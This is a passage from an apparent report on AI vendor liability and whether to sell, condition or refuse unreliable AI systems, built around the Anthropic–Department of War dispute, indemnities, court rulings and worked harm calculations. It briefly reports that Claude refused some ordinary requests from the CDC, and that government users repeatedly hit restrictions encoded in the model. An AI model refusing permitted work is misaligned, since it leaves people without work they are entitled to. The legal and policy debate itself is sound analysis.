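A signature may not be enough either. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1989), a case about Navy divers who died in a submarine's diving chamber, a federal appeals court held that officials don't approve a design if they sign off on the contractor's decisions without a real review. The vendor would be in a better position if the department had studied the model's errors and chosen its settings. For example, officials might have compared several thresholds and picked one that mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles because a stricter one missed too many real targets. Scalia wanted to protect that kind of trade-off. Some courts have also found approval where the government kept ordering a product after learning of its flaw.

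Whether the model conforms depends on how the parties write the specification. If the specification allows the model to mislabel up to 1% of civilian vehicles in a stated set of conditions, a model that makes 100 mistakes among 10,000 such vehicles conforms. If the specification requires only "accurate identification", the driver can cite the mislabeling of his truck as proof that the model didn't conform. The vendor also can't assume that approval of one version covers the next, which may make different mistakes.

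The duty to warn is the easiest condition to meet for a vendor that tests carefully. Courts have generally asked what the supplier actually knew, so a vendor that hands over all its test results has done most of what the condition requires. An internal memo that a patient could use to sue the hospital's vendor could help a military vendor defend itself, if it gave the memo to the department. As with warnings to the hospital's doctors, a specific warning, such as that the error rate rises to 6% at dusk, is more useful than a general one.

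A vendor that sells the department a standard product would therefore probably fail the *Boyle* test, even if the department was willing to accept the risk, but one that builds a custom system to a detailed specification might pass.

### Contractors that do more or less than the government asked

Two Supreme Court rulings in 2026 made contractors' protection less certain. One of them, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, concerned a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan that fractured the skull of Winston Hencely, a US soldier, and injured his brain. The bomber worked on the base for a Fluor subcontractor, and an Army investigation blamed Fluor for failing to supervise him properly. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's claims against Fluor because they arose from combat operations, but the Supreme Court let them proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct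 he complained of.

An AI vendor could face a similar argument. The department may have authorised soldiers to use the model, but it's unlikely to have ordered the vendor to build one that mistakes trucks for troop carriers. The vendor would have to show that the mistake resulted from something the department decided.

*GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* concerned when a contractor can appeal the rejection of such a defence. Immigration detainees in Colorado sued GEO, a private prison company, over work they said it had forced them to do. GEO relied on *Yearsley*, a 1940 ruling that protects contractors that do what the government lawfully authorised and directed. When the trial judge rejected this defence, GEO tried to appeal immediately. The Supreme Court held that GEO had to wait until the case was over, because *Yearsley* gives contractors a defence to liability and doesn't exempt them from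 being sued. An AI vendor with a good defence might therefore still have to hand over its test records and go through a trial before an appeals court considers that defence.

### When the government agrees to pay

The vendor could also ask for an indemnity, but most federal officials have no power to give one. The Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress hasn't provided, and an indemnity without a cap could exceed whatever Congress has provided. Procurement rules therefore make such a clause unenforceable if it appears in a supplier's standard terms. The indemnities that AI companies receive from ordinary customers probably wouldn't bind a federal agency.

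Courts have also refused to infer an indemnity from the government's role in designing a product. During the Vietnam War, the government required chemical companies to make the herbicide Agent Orange to its specifications. In 1984 the companies agreed to a $180 million settlement with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. Two of them sued the government for reimbursement, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). An AI vendor that voluntarily sold the government a standard product would have a weaker claim than those companies had.

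The main exception is Public Law 85-804, which Congress passed in 1958 with nuclear work and missile fuels in mind. It lets a department's leadership indemnify a contractor for "unusually hazardous" risks, but the contract has to define the risk. The indemnity applies to losses that insurance doesn't cover, and a contractor can lose it if its senior managers commit wilful misconduct or act in bad faith.

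Suppose the vendor's insurance covers $40 million and the victims of several mistaken strikes win $100 million. The government owes the vendor the other $60 million if the contract defines the hazard as "injury resulting from the model's misidentification of a vehicle", but owes nothing if the contract mentions only cyberattacks on the model. The vendor should also ask for this protection before it signs, because the department has little reason to grant it afterwards.

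Congress created a different kind of protection in the SAFETY Act of 2002, after the September 11 attacks made insurers reluctant to cover anti-terrorism products. A vendor can ask the Department of Homeland Security to designate its technology under the Act. If a terrorist attack then leads to claims against the vendor, its liability can't exceed the insurance the department required it to carry, and the victims can't get punitive damages. If the department also certifies the technology, courts presume that the contractor defence applies unless a claimant proves fraud or wilful misconduct in the vendor's application to the department.

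The protection would suit a model that looks for weapons in stadium bags. If it misses a bomb, the vendor might owe $50 million instead of $400 million, and the victims would bear the rest of the loss. But the Act applies only to claims that arise from an act of terrorism, so the vendor would have no protection if the model mistook an umbrella for a rifle and guards injured the person carrying it. The Act wouldn't cover the truck driver in Nevada either.

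### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows what can happen when a vendor tells such a buyer that its model isn't ready. The department had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, without recorded complaints about supply-chain risk, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil. According to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January, during the negotiations, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

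Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two restrictions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, even where the law allows it. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, because he thought today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He didn't object to such weapons on principle, and thought they might one day prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department hadn't accepted.

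Only the refusal over autonomous weapons is mainly a judgment about reliability, because better research could remove that objection but not the objection to surveillance. Amodei's public statement contained no error rate, so an outsider can't tell how far Claude was from being ready. He had gone into more detail privately in an email of 15 January, which told the department that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". That is the kind of warning *Boyle* requires, if it was detailed enough for an officer to use.

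The department objected to giving a supplier a veto. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and, according to an undisputed account from Anthropic's head of policy, called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

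Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he meant a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. Anthropic had apparently meant to be flexible, but a commander could reasonably dislike having to call a supplier during an attack. The two sides could have avoided the problem by agreeing on exceptions in advance, for instance by allowing a use once the model had passed a particular test.

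Michael also cited a question an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as the software company Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

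### A restriction the vendor couldn't enforce

The veto was weaker in practice than it sounded. The Northern District of California found that the usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it, couldn't read the department's prompts, and couldn't change or shut down a model once the department was using it. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. If an officer had used Claude to select targets without supervision, the company might never have found out.

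The department didn't have to rely on Anthropic's word about the model either. Before approving each new version Anthropic supplied, the department and outside cloud companies ran their own security tests and evaluations, which Anthropic didn't supervise. They gave the model tasks that resembled real work and compared its behaviour with baselines and human responses.

In a lawsuit over a mistake by Claude, the company could argue, as the maker of the exploding boiler did in Cardozo's earlier case, that this testing shows the buyer had checked the product for itself. That argument would be weaker if the tests hadn't covered the use in which the mistake happened.

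Anthropic also influences Claude through training, which doesn't depend on any contract. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. One court saw this as a minor incident, and the other as evidence of a security risk.

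### Two courts and two definitions of risk

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two similarly worded statutes. Anthropic had to challenge its designation under each statute in a different court.

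| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
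| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and misused section 3252. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, but Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted this. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", and agencies were soon discussing how to use Anthropic's next model, Mythos. Lin also stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor.

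In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority upheld the designation under the 2018 Act. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing some tasks, and that government users had encountered them more than once. Anthropic replied that it had no hidden way into a deployed model, but the majority pointed out that the department would need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic's training. The majority read "manipulate" to mean only controlling a product skilfully, so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference.

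Judge Henderson dissented. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that she read "manipulate" together with nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had told the department exactly which restrictions it wanted. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit on its product becomes a security risk if the department thinks the limit unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case, but the concern is serious. The majority's reasoning could also apply to a vendor that sold the military a model with a lock like the one suggested for the hospital.

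At the hearing in May, both judges who later formed the majority referred to the model's unpredictability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a good reason to be careful with any AI model, but it can't explain why the department excluded Anthropic and not its competitors. The explanation must be the restrictions and the lack of trust.

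The difference in wording explains much of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events. Katsas noted that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused the contract term (reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Lin noted that the department had also tolerated the restrictions for two years, and acted the day after Amodei's public statement.

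The timing can't settle this, because Amodei's statement both rejected the contract term and publicly criticized the department. Lin's best evidence is Michael's memo, which tied the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas's best evidence is Hegseth's announcement, which was full of insults but repeatedly stated the demand for access for every lawful purpose.

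The D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain for now. Anthropic had told the California court that the government's measures could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they all stood. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

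On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it was worried about. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

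*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin's ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is a conservative think tank, and he supported the government in the D.C. case. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off during an operation, which lessens the uncertainty Thayer describes.

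### Who would be liable for a mistake by Claude

The two courts ruled on free speech, fair procedure and the meaning of two procurement laws. Neither decided who is liable if an unreliable model injures somebody. A court hearing an injury claim would start with ordinary product liability and then consider *Boyle*.

If Anthropic had accepted "any lawful use", the clause would have allowed the department to use Claude in an autonomous weapon. But the clause wouldn't by itself have satisfied *Boyle* or stopped people injured by the weapon from suing. Anthropic's emails would have been useful evidence that it had warned the department, but they would also have shown that it sold the model for a use it believed to be unsafe.

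The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders. It also provides that nobody is liable for damages that result from complying with such an order. If the government had carried out its threat to use the Act and compelled Anthropic to supply Claude, the company might have had a better defence against liability than if it had agreed to supply it. That defence would still be uncertain, and in *Hercules* the Supreme Court refused to treat the provision as a promise of reimbursement.

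### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but that the models won't independently direct autonomous weapons where the law, regulations or department policy requires human control. A few days later, the company added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

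OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety software running, and involve staff with security clearances. If those arrangements work, OpenAI may see more of how the department uses its models than Anthropic did. In an internal memo that the press published, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken over the business, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work.

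Press reports describe similar terms at other AI companies. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems in February. In April, The Information reported that Google's agreement describes the company's AI as not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

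The limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's agreement depends heavily on the department's own policy, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person must approve each attack. The department may therefore be able to field a weapon that selects its own targets without breaching OpenAI's terms, as long as the weapon meets the directive's other requirements.

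The directive requires the department to test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts, and show that it works as intended. For most weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, senior officials have to approve the project before development begins and again before troops receive the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking its vendors, so a vendor that depends on a particular safeguard should put the wording of that safeguard into the contract.

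Software that only recommends targets probably falls outside the senior review, because a person still decides whether to attack. Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons wouldn't have covered it either.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after the president's order, while the department was still phasing Claude out. Newsweek reported in November that Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help officers find and select targets, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

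Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei had said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His uncertainty is consistent with the court record, according to which Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts.

The cause remains in dispute. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

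If an old database listed the school as a military building, even a perfectly reliable model could have passed the mistake on. If the model misread a recent image, more of the fault would lie with the vendor. If somebody warned that the building was a school and officers approved the strike anyway, the human review failed, perhaps partly because of the pace of work. All three could have contributed.

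The families would find it very hard to get compensation in a US court, whatever the cause. In 1988 an American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies that helped make the ship's air-defence system, which they said was defective. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), reasoning that neither the government nor the companies owed a duty of care to people the military attacks in combat, even by mistake. *Hencely* may give such families a new argument against contractors, but the contractor in that case, Fluor, had allegedly failed to follow the military's instructions, whereas the maker of a targeting system would say that the military used its product as intended.

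A vendor could therefore escape liability for a strike like the one in Minab and still not learn whether its model had contributed to it. Without knowing that, the vendor can't correct a fault or warn other users. It could ask for a contract term requiring the department to tell the vendor's cleared staff whenever the model may have contributed to a civilian death, and to show them the relevant inputs and outputs. This term wouldn't give the vendor a veto over operations, so the department would have less reason to refuse it.

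## Decide whether to sell, add conditions or refuse

Once a vendor has tested its system and the buyer's reviewers and negotiated a contract, it has most of the evidence it can get before a sale. It can then sell, sell with conditions, or refuse. The buyer's promises will usually affect that choice, but in some cases the vendor should decide based on how reliable it thinks the system is, whatever the buyer is willing to sign.

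### Who loses when oversight fails

Suppose one missed finding in ten causes serious harm, such as death or permanent disability, and each case costs $1 million in compensation. If the hospital's reviewers catch 90% of the model's 200 misses a year, 20 remain, so two people suffer serious harm and compensation totals $2 million. If the reviewers catch only 30%, 140 remain, so 14 people suffer serious harm and compensation totals $14 million.

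The vendor earns a margin of $3 million a year on the contract and pays all the claims first. The hospital has promised to reimburse up to $5 million. If oversight works, the hospital repays the full $2 million and the vendor keeps its margin. If oversight fails, the vendor recovers $5 million, bears the other $9 million and ends the year $6 million down. If p is the chance that oversight fails, the vendor's expected profit in millions of dollars is

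3(1 − p) − 6p = 3 − 9p

This is zero when p is one in three. At any lower chance of failure, the sale makes money on average. A larger indemnity makes the vendor willing to accept a higher chance:

| Most the hospital will reimburse | Vendor's result if oversight works | Vendor's result if oversight fails | Break-even chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million gain | $11 million loss | 1 in 12 |
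| $5 million | $3 million gain | $6 million loss | 1 in 3 |
| $8 million | $3 million gain | $3 million loss | 1 in 2 |
| $11 million | $3 million gain | Breaks even | The vendor can't lose |

In every row, 12 more people suffer serious harm if oversight fails, whoever pays. With the $11 million indemnity, the vendor wouldn't lose money even if the review were certain to fail. The hospital would then have a strong financial reason to make the review work, but the vendor would have almost no financial reason to check whether it does.

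The break-even point for patients is different and depends on how well the hospital does without the model. Suppose its doctors now miss 100 dangerous findings a year, and 10 people suffer serious harm as a result. With the model, the expected number harmed is 2 + 12p, which is lower than 10 when p is below two in three. If the chance of failure is 50%, the sale would spare two people a year on average, but the vendor would expect to lose $1.5 million and would probably refuse.

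If the doctors now miss only 40 findings, four people suffer serious harm, and the model helps only if p is below one in six. At a one-in-four chance of failure, the vendor would expect to make $750,000 while one more patient a year suffered serious harm. So a vendor that considers only its own liability can refuse sales that would help patients and agree to sales that would hurt them.

By the same calculation, selling without a trial earns the vendor nothing on average if the chance of failure is one in three. If a trial with planted scans reliably reveals bad oversight, the vendor can refuse to sell in those cases and earn $3 million in the others, an average of $2 million before the cost of the trial. Any trial that costs less than $2 million therefore leaves the vendor with a profit on average.

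### Reasons to refuse

Vendors often know best how their products fail. Titone relied on this when he refused to let the maker of the unguarded textile machine pass on its loss, and Amodei relied on it when he told the Department of War that Claude wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The department answered that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools, according to Judge Lin's summary in the March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The department has a point, because it had tested Claude itself and knew how its officers used the model. A vendor's superior knowledge is always a reason to tell the buyer what it knows, but it is a reason to refuse only if the buyer can't use that information to prevent the harm.

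A second reason is that the people at risk haven't agreed to bear it. In *(Ir-)Responsible by Design*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues ask what say the people likely to be harmed by faulty technology have in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A defender of the sale could reply that those people didn't choose the vendor to speak for them either. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues accept this, and want neither national governments nor US companies to decide alone. But a company needs less authority to stay out of a risky project than to impose the risk on others. That argument is weaker when refusing also leaves people worse off, as it might at a hospital whose doctors miss many bleeds.

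The buyer may also gain from moving fast while others bear the risk. The hospital saves on radiologists' time, but its patients suffer if the review fails. In his January memo, Hegseth openly preferred the risk of imperfect AI to the risk of moving too slowly. In his defence, an army that waits may lose soldiers or a war, and Dorsey and colleagues acknowledge that military planners may see restrictions as limits their enemies won't observe. The vendor also has a reason to hurry, since it earns its margin sooner if it sells sooner. It should ask the buyer who would be hurt by a delay and who would be hurt by a mistake. Urgency is a poor reason to sell if a delay would cost only money but a mistake could kill someone outside the deal.

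Finally, compensation can't undo a death. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that puts American soldiers and civilians at risk. Taken literally, that standard would rule out almost every vehicle, medicine and weapon. Scalia recognised in *Boyle* that designers of military equipment have to trade some safety for performance. The permanence of death can't by itself justify refusing a sale, but it does mean that the vendor shouldn't count an indemnity as a reduction in risk.

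### Reasons to sell

Just as the vendor knows the model, the buyer knows the place where it will be used. Engel made this argument when he thought it logical for a factory owner to supply the guards, and New York's highest court made it about the bus company that declined a reversing alarm. A hospital knows its patients, scanners and night shifts, but nobody knows before a trial how often its doctors will catch this model's errors. A buyer that is confident in its reviewers should have little objection to a trial.

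For military sales, the most important objection is democratic. Thayer argues that the officials most accountable to the American people should define the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, took the same view in April, saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department rather than a technology company, and that he called a ruling for the government "a resounding victory for military readiness".

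A vendor can accept all of this and still refuse to sell, because declining a contract doesn't stop the government from buying elsewhere. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and may choose other contractors, and he offered to help it switch. Thayer also accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but he objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems and keeps a "private veto" over lawful operations. His argument therefore counts much more against a sale with restrictions than against an outright refusal.

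Restrictions are normal in commercial contracts, though. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that vendors often limit use in certain countries or industries, or by children, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can look for others. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) adds that Congress has told federal agencies for over thirty years to buy commercial technology where practicable, usually on commercial terms. The associations' members want to keep selling that way, but the law they cite does favour it. Dorsey and colleagues also question whether accountability works as Thayer describes. A government that interprets the law for itself can call almost any use lawful, and foreign civilians can't vote it out.

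A vendor that refuses may also lose the sale to a worse supplier. Before the Pentagon and Anthropic split, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues warned in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that companies that decline military uses may be replaced. They named Google, OpenAI and xAI as ready alternatives, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the split.

The strength of the "someone else will do it" argument depends on how likely a rival is to make the sale. Suppose the hospital's review catches only 30% of misses. With the vendor's model, 14 people a year would suffer serious harm. With a rival's model, which misses 6% of dangerous findings instead of 4%, the number would be 21. If nobody sells, the doctors miss 40 findings a year and four people suffer serious harm. Refusing is then better for patients unless the rival is more than about 59% likely to make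 the sale. A vendor that relies on this argument should be able to explain why it thinks the chance is that high.

A vendor's refusal can also improve what the buyer gets instead. The hospital, for example, now knows which questions to ask the rival vendor. According to Chatham House, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out to amend an agreement with the Pentagon after a public backlash, saying it looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic's refusal probably contributed to that backlash, though it's hard to tell how much the changes improved the agreement.

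The hospital could argue that delay also harms people, as Hegseth argues about war. If its doctors now miss 300 findings a year, 30 people suffer serious harm, compared with two if it had the model and a working review. A three-month wait would then mean about seven more people seriously harmed or killed. The best reply is that the vendor can deliver some of the benefit immediately. Radiologists could keep reading every scan while the model moves suspicious ones to the front of the queue and prompts a second look when a doctor has found nothing. Nobody would yet rely on the model to declare a scan clear, which is the part of the system that isn't ready.

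Critics also suspect that vendors use safety as a cover for values or profits. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

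These critics were discussing cooperation between rivals, but a single vendor can have mixed motives too. It might call its scan reader unready because a more expensive version is due next year. The buyer can check by asking what trial result would change the vendor's mind. A vendor that names one, such as a catch rate of 87.5% in a trial with 100 planted scans, is making a reliability judgment. If no result would be enough, the vendor is objecting to something other than reliability. Values can also be a good reason to refuse, as with Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, but a vendor shouldn't present them as a reliability judgment.

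Money doesn't easily explain Anthropic's refusal, given how much business the company stood to lose. However, Chatham House noted that downloads of Claude rose afterwards, so the refusal also brought Anthropic some business. Dorsey and colleagues criticise the company for objecting mainly to the technology's present reliability. They argue that this objection leaves room for autonomous weapons once the technology improves, and diverts attention from whether a machine should make such decisions about people at all.

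### Four rules for the decision

These arguments support different rules, which conflict in cases such as the hospital and an autonomous version of the earlier drone system. An officer's checks miss 40 of the 100 civilian vehicles that the earlier system mislabels each year. With nobody checking the autonomous version, all 100 could be attacked.

| Rule | Hospital | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
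| Defer to an informed buyer | Sell once the managers know the miss rate and the trial results | Sell once the ministry knows the error rate |
| Sell if the pledge passes a test | Sell if reviewers catch at least 87.5% of the misses | Refuse, unless the ministry has some other safeguard to test |
| Refuse if no reasonable user would deploy the system | Sell, because some clinics would benefit | Sell, because some commander could use it safely |
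| Refuse if severe, irreversible harm to third parties remains likely | Sell only if the review works | Refuse for any area with civilian traffic |

A vendor can defer to a buyer that bears the risk itself. A company that wants an unreliable model to sort its own old invoices, for example, can decide how many mistakes it will tolerate. But the hospital and the ministry would be accepting risks on behalf of patients and motorists, so the fact that they are well informed isn't enough reason to defer to them.

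Testing the pledge works well for the hospital because its safeguard is a person whose work the vendor can measure. A fully autonomous weapon has no such person. The ministry might instead promise that an officer will watch the system and stop any bad attack, which the vendor can test. If the weapon fires four seconds after choosing a target and the officer needs ten to check the target, the officer can't prevent the attack. This rule's weakness is that a pledge can pass its test and still leave too much harm, unless the vendor bases the pass mark on a tolerable number of injuries.

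The reasonable-user rule borrows the idea behind section 6(c) of the Restatement, on drugs and devices, and has the same fault, which is that a product passes if it has one suitable user. A navy might safely use the weapon against unmanned boats in open sea closed to other traffic, so the rule would also allow a sale to an army that wants to use it on city roads. As with section 6(c), the vendor should judge each use separately, from the point of view of the people at risk.

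The fourth rule resembles the Arms Trade Treaty's test of overriding risk. It applies to the right people, but "likely" needs a definition. Even with a good review, the hospital can expect two patients a year to suffer serious harm, and the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 86%. Read literally, the rule would forbid this sale and most medical care. A more sensible version would require the vendor to compare the harm with what would happen without the sale and to apply the limit it chose before testing. With a working review, the hospital's 20 misses are below the vendor's limit of 25 and below the 40 that even the better set of doctors would miss alone.

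The same comparison could favour an autonomous weapon. If soldiers in the same conditions would wrongly identify 200 of the 10,000 civilian vehicles that the drones see in a year, a machine that makes 100 mistakes might save lives, and it would be odd to refuse to sell it because it isn't perfect. This is probably the best argument against a permanent ban on such sales. But it requires figures for both the soldiers and the machine under realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to fool the machine. Drones that run the same model can also all make the same mistake at once. And compliance with some legal duties can't be measured by an error rate. As Dorsey and colleagues point out, an attack on a real military target can still be unlawful if it would cause excessive civilian harm, and somebody has to judge that at the time.

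The best policy combines the fourth rule with the second. A vendor's reliability judgment should settle the matter when three things are true:

- A failure could kill or permanently injure people who haven't agreed to the risk.
- The vendor has no good evidence that the system, with its safeguards, would cause less harm than the present arrangement and stay within the limit set beforehand.
- The buyer can't show that its oversight catches the errors in time.

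Neither a signature nor an indemnity from the buyer changes these facts. US negligence law also gives the vendor a selfish reason to follow the same policy, because under section 389 of the 1965 Restatement, a warning doesn't protect a supplier that should expect its dangerous product to stay unsafe. On the figures above, the vendor should refuse to let the model clear scans with a 30% catch rate, and refuse to supply the autonomous weapon for city roads. It can sell to the hospital if the reviewers pass their trial.

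Under the second condition, the vendor must justify the sale. This could keep a useful product off the market forever, because real use produces some of the missing evidence. The vendor can reduce this problem by selling something more limited than the buyer asked for.

### Selling with conditions

Narrowing the use often removes more risk than it costs in benefits. In an earlier example, patients over 80 accounted for a tenth of the cleared scans but half of the model's misses. If the model never clears their scans and radiologists read them in the ordinary way, only 100 of its misses depend on the one-minute review. Even if that review catches just 30%, 70 remain instead of 140, and seven people suffer serious harm instead of 14. (The radiologists will also overlook some bleeds in the older patients, so the vendor should measure that too.)

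A staged rollout limits how many people a mistake can reach before someone notices. The hospital network could start with one site that does 10,000 scans a year. In three months the model would miss about five dangerous findings there, and a failed review would let through three or four. Across the whole network, it would let through 35 in the same period. But five misses are far too few for measuring a catch rate, so a quiet first stage proves very little. The vendor still needs planted scans, and should write down in advance which result allows the next stage:

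1. The model only changes the order in which radiologists read scans.
2. After the reviewers pass the trial, the model clears scans of patients under 80 at one site.
3. After a retest, it does so at every site.
4. It clears older patients' scans only if a new version, or a longer review, meets the same limit for them.

Technical limits enforce conditions that people might forget or ignore. The software could block scans from a site that hasn't reached the right stage. A military vendor could restrict a system to a mapped area and a set period, and make an attack impossible without an officer's separate approval. The vendor should find out whether a buyer that runs the system itself could remove these limits.

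Dorsey and colleagues recommend that contracts state clearly which military uses are permitted, which aren't, and what oversight applies. They thought OpenAI's wording on human control was open to flexible interpretation. A vendor could instead make the sale conditional on the legal review that Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Only some states carry out these reviews, and the reviews vary in rigour, so the vendor should ask what the review tested.

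A vendor that sets conditions on a sale to the US government risks being excluded. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion after the company refused to relax its restrictions, and the trade associations behind TechNet's brief warn that technology companies will reconsider whether government business is worth the trouble. A test agreed in advance makes a dispute less likely. For example, the clause "The system may select targets in this area once it mislabels fewer than 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles in the department's own tests" gives a commander a goal to work towards. A department that insists on "any lawful use" may reject that clause too, and then the vendor has to choose between selling without conditions and not selling.

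Whatever the vendor decides, someone may ask it to explain the decision years later. It should keep a short record, written at the time, that contains:

- the exact use and the test results for it
- the limit on tolerable harm, and the date the vendor set it
- an estimate of the harm without the system, and its source
- the catch rate in the trial, and the time the reviewers had
- the safeguards the vendor offered and the buyer's reasons for declining any
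- the name of whoever decided, and any objections from staff
- the evidence that would change the decision, and the date of the next review

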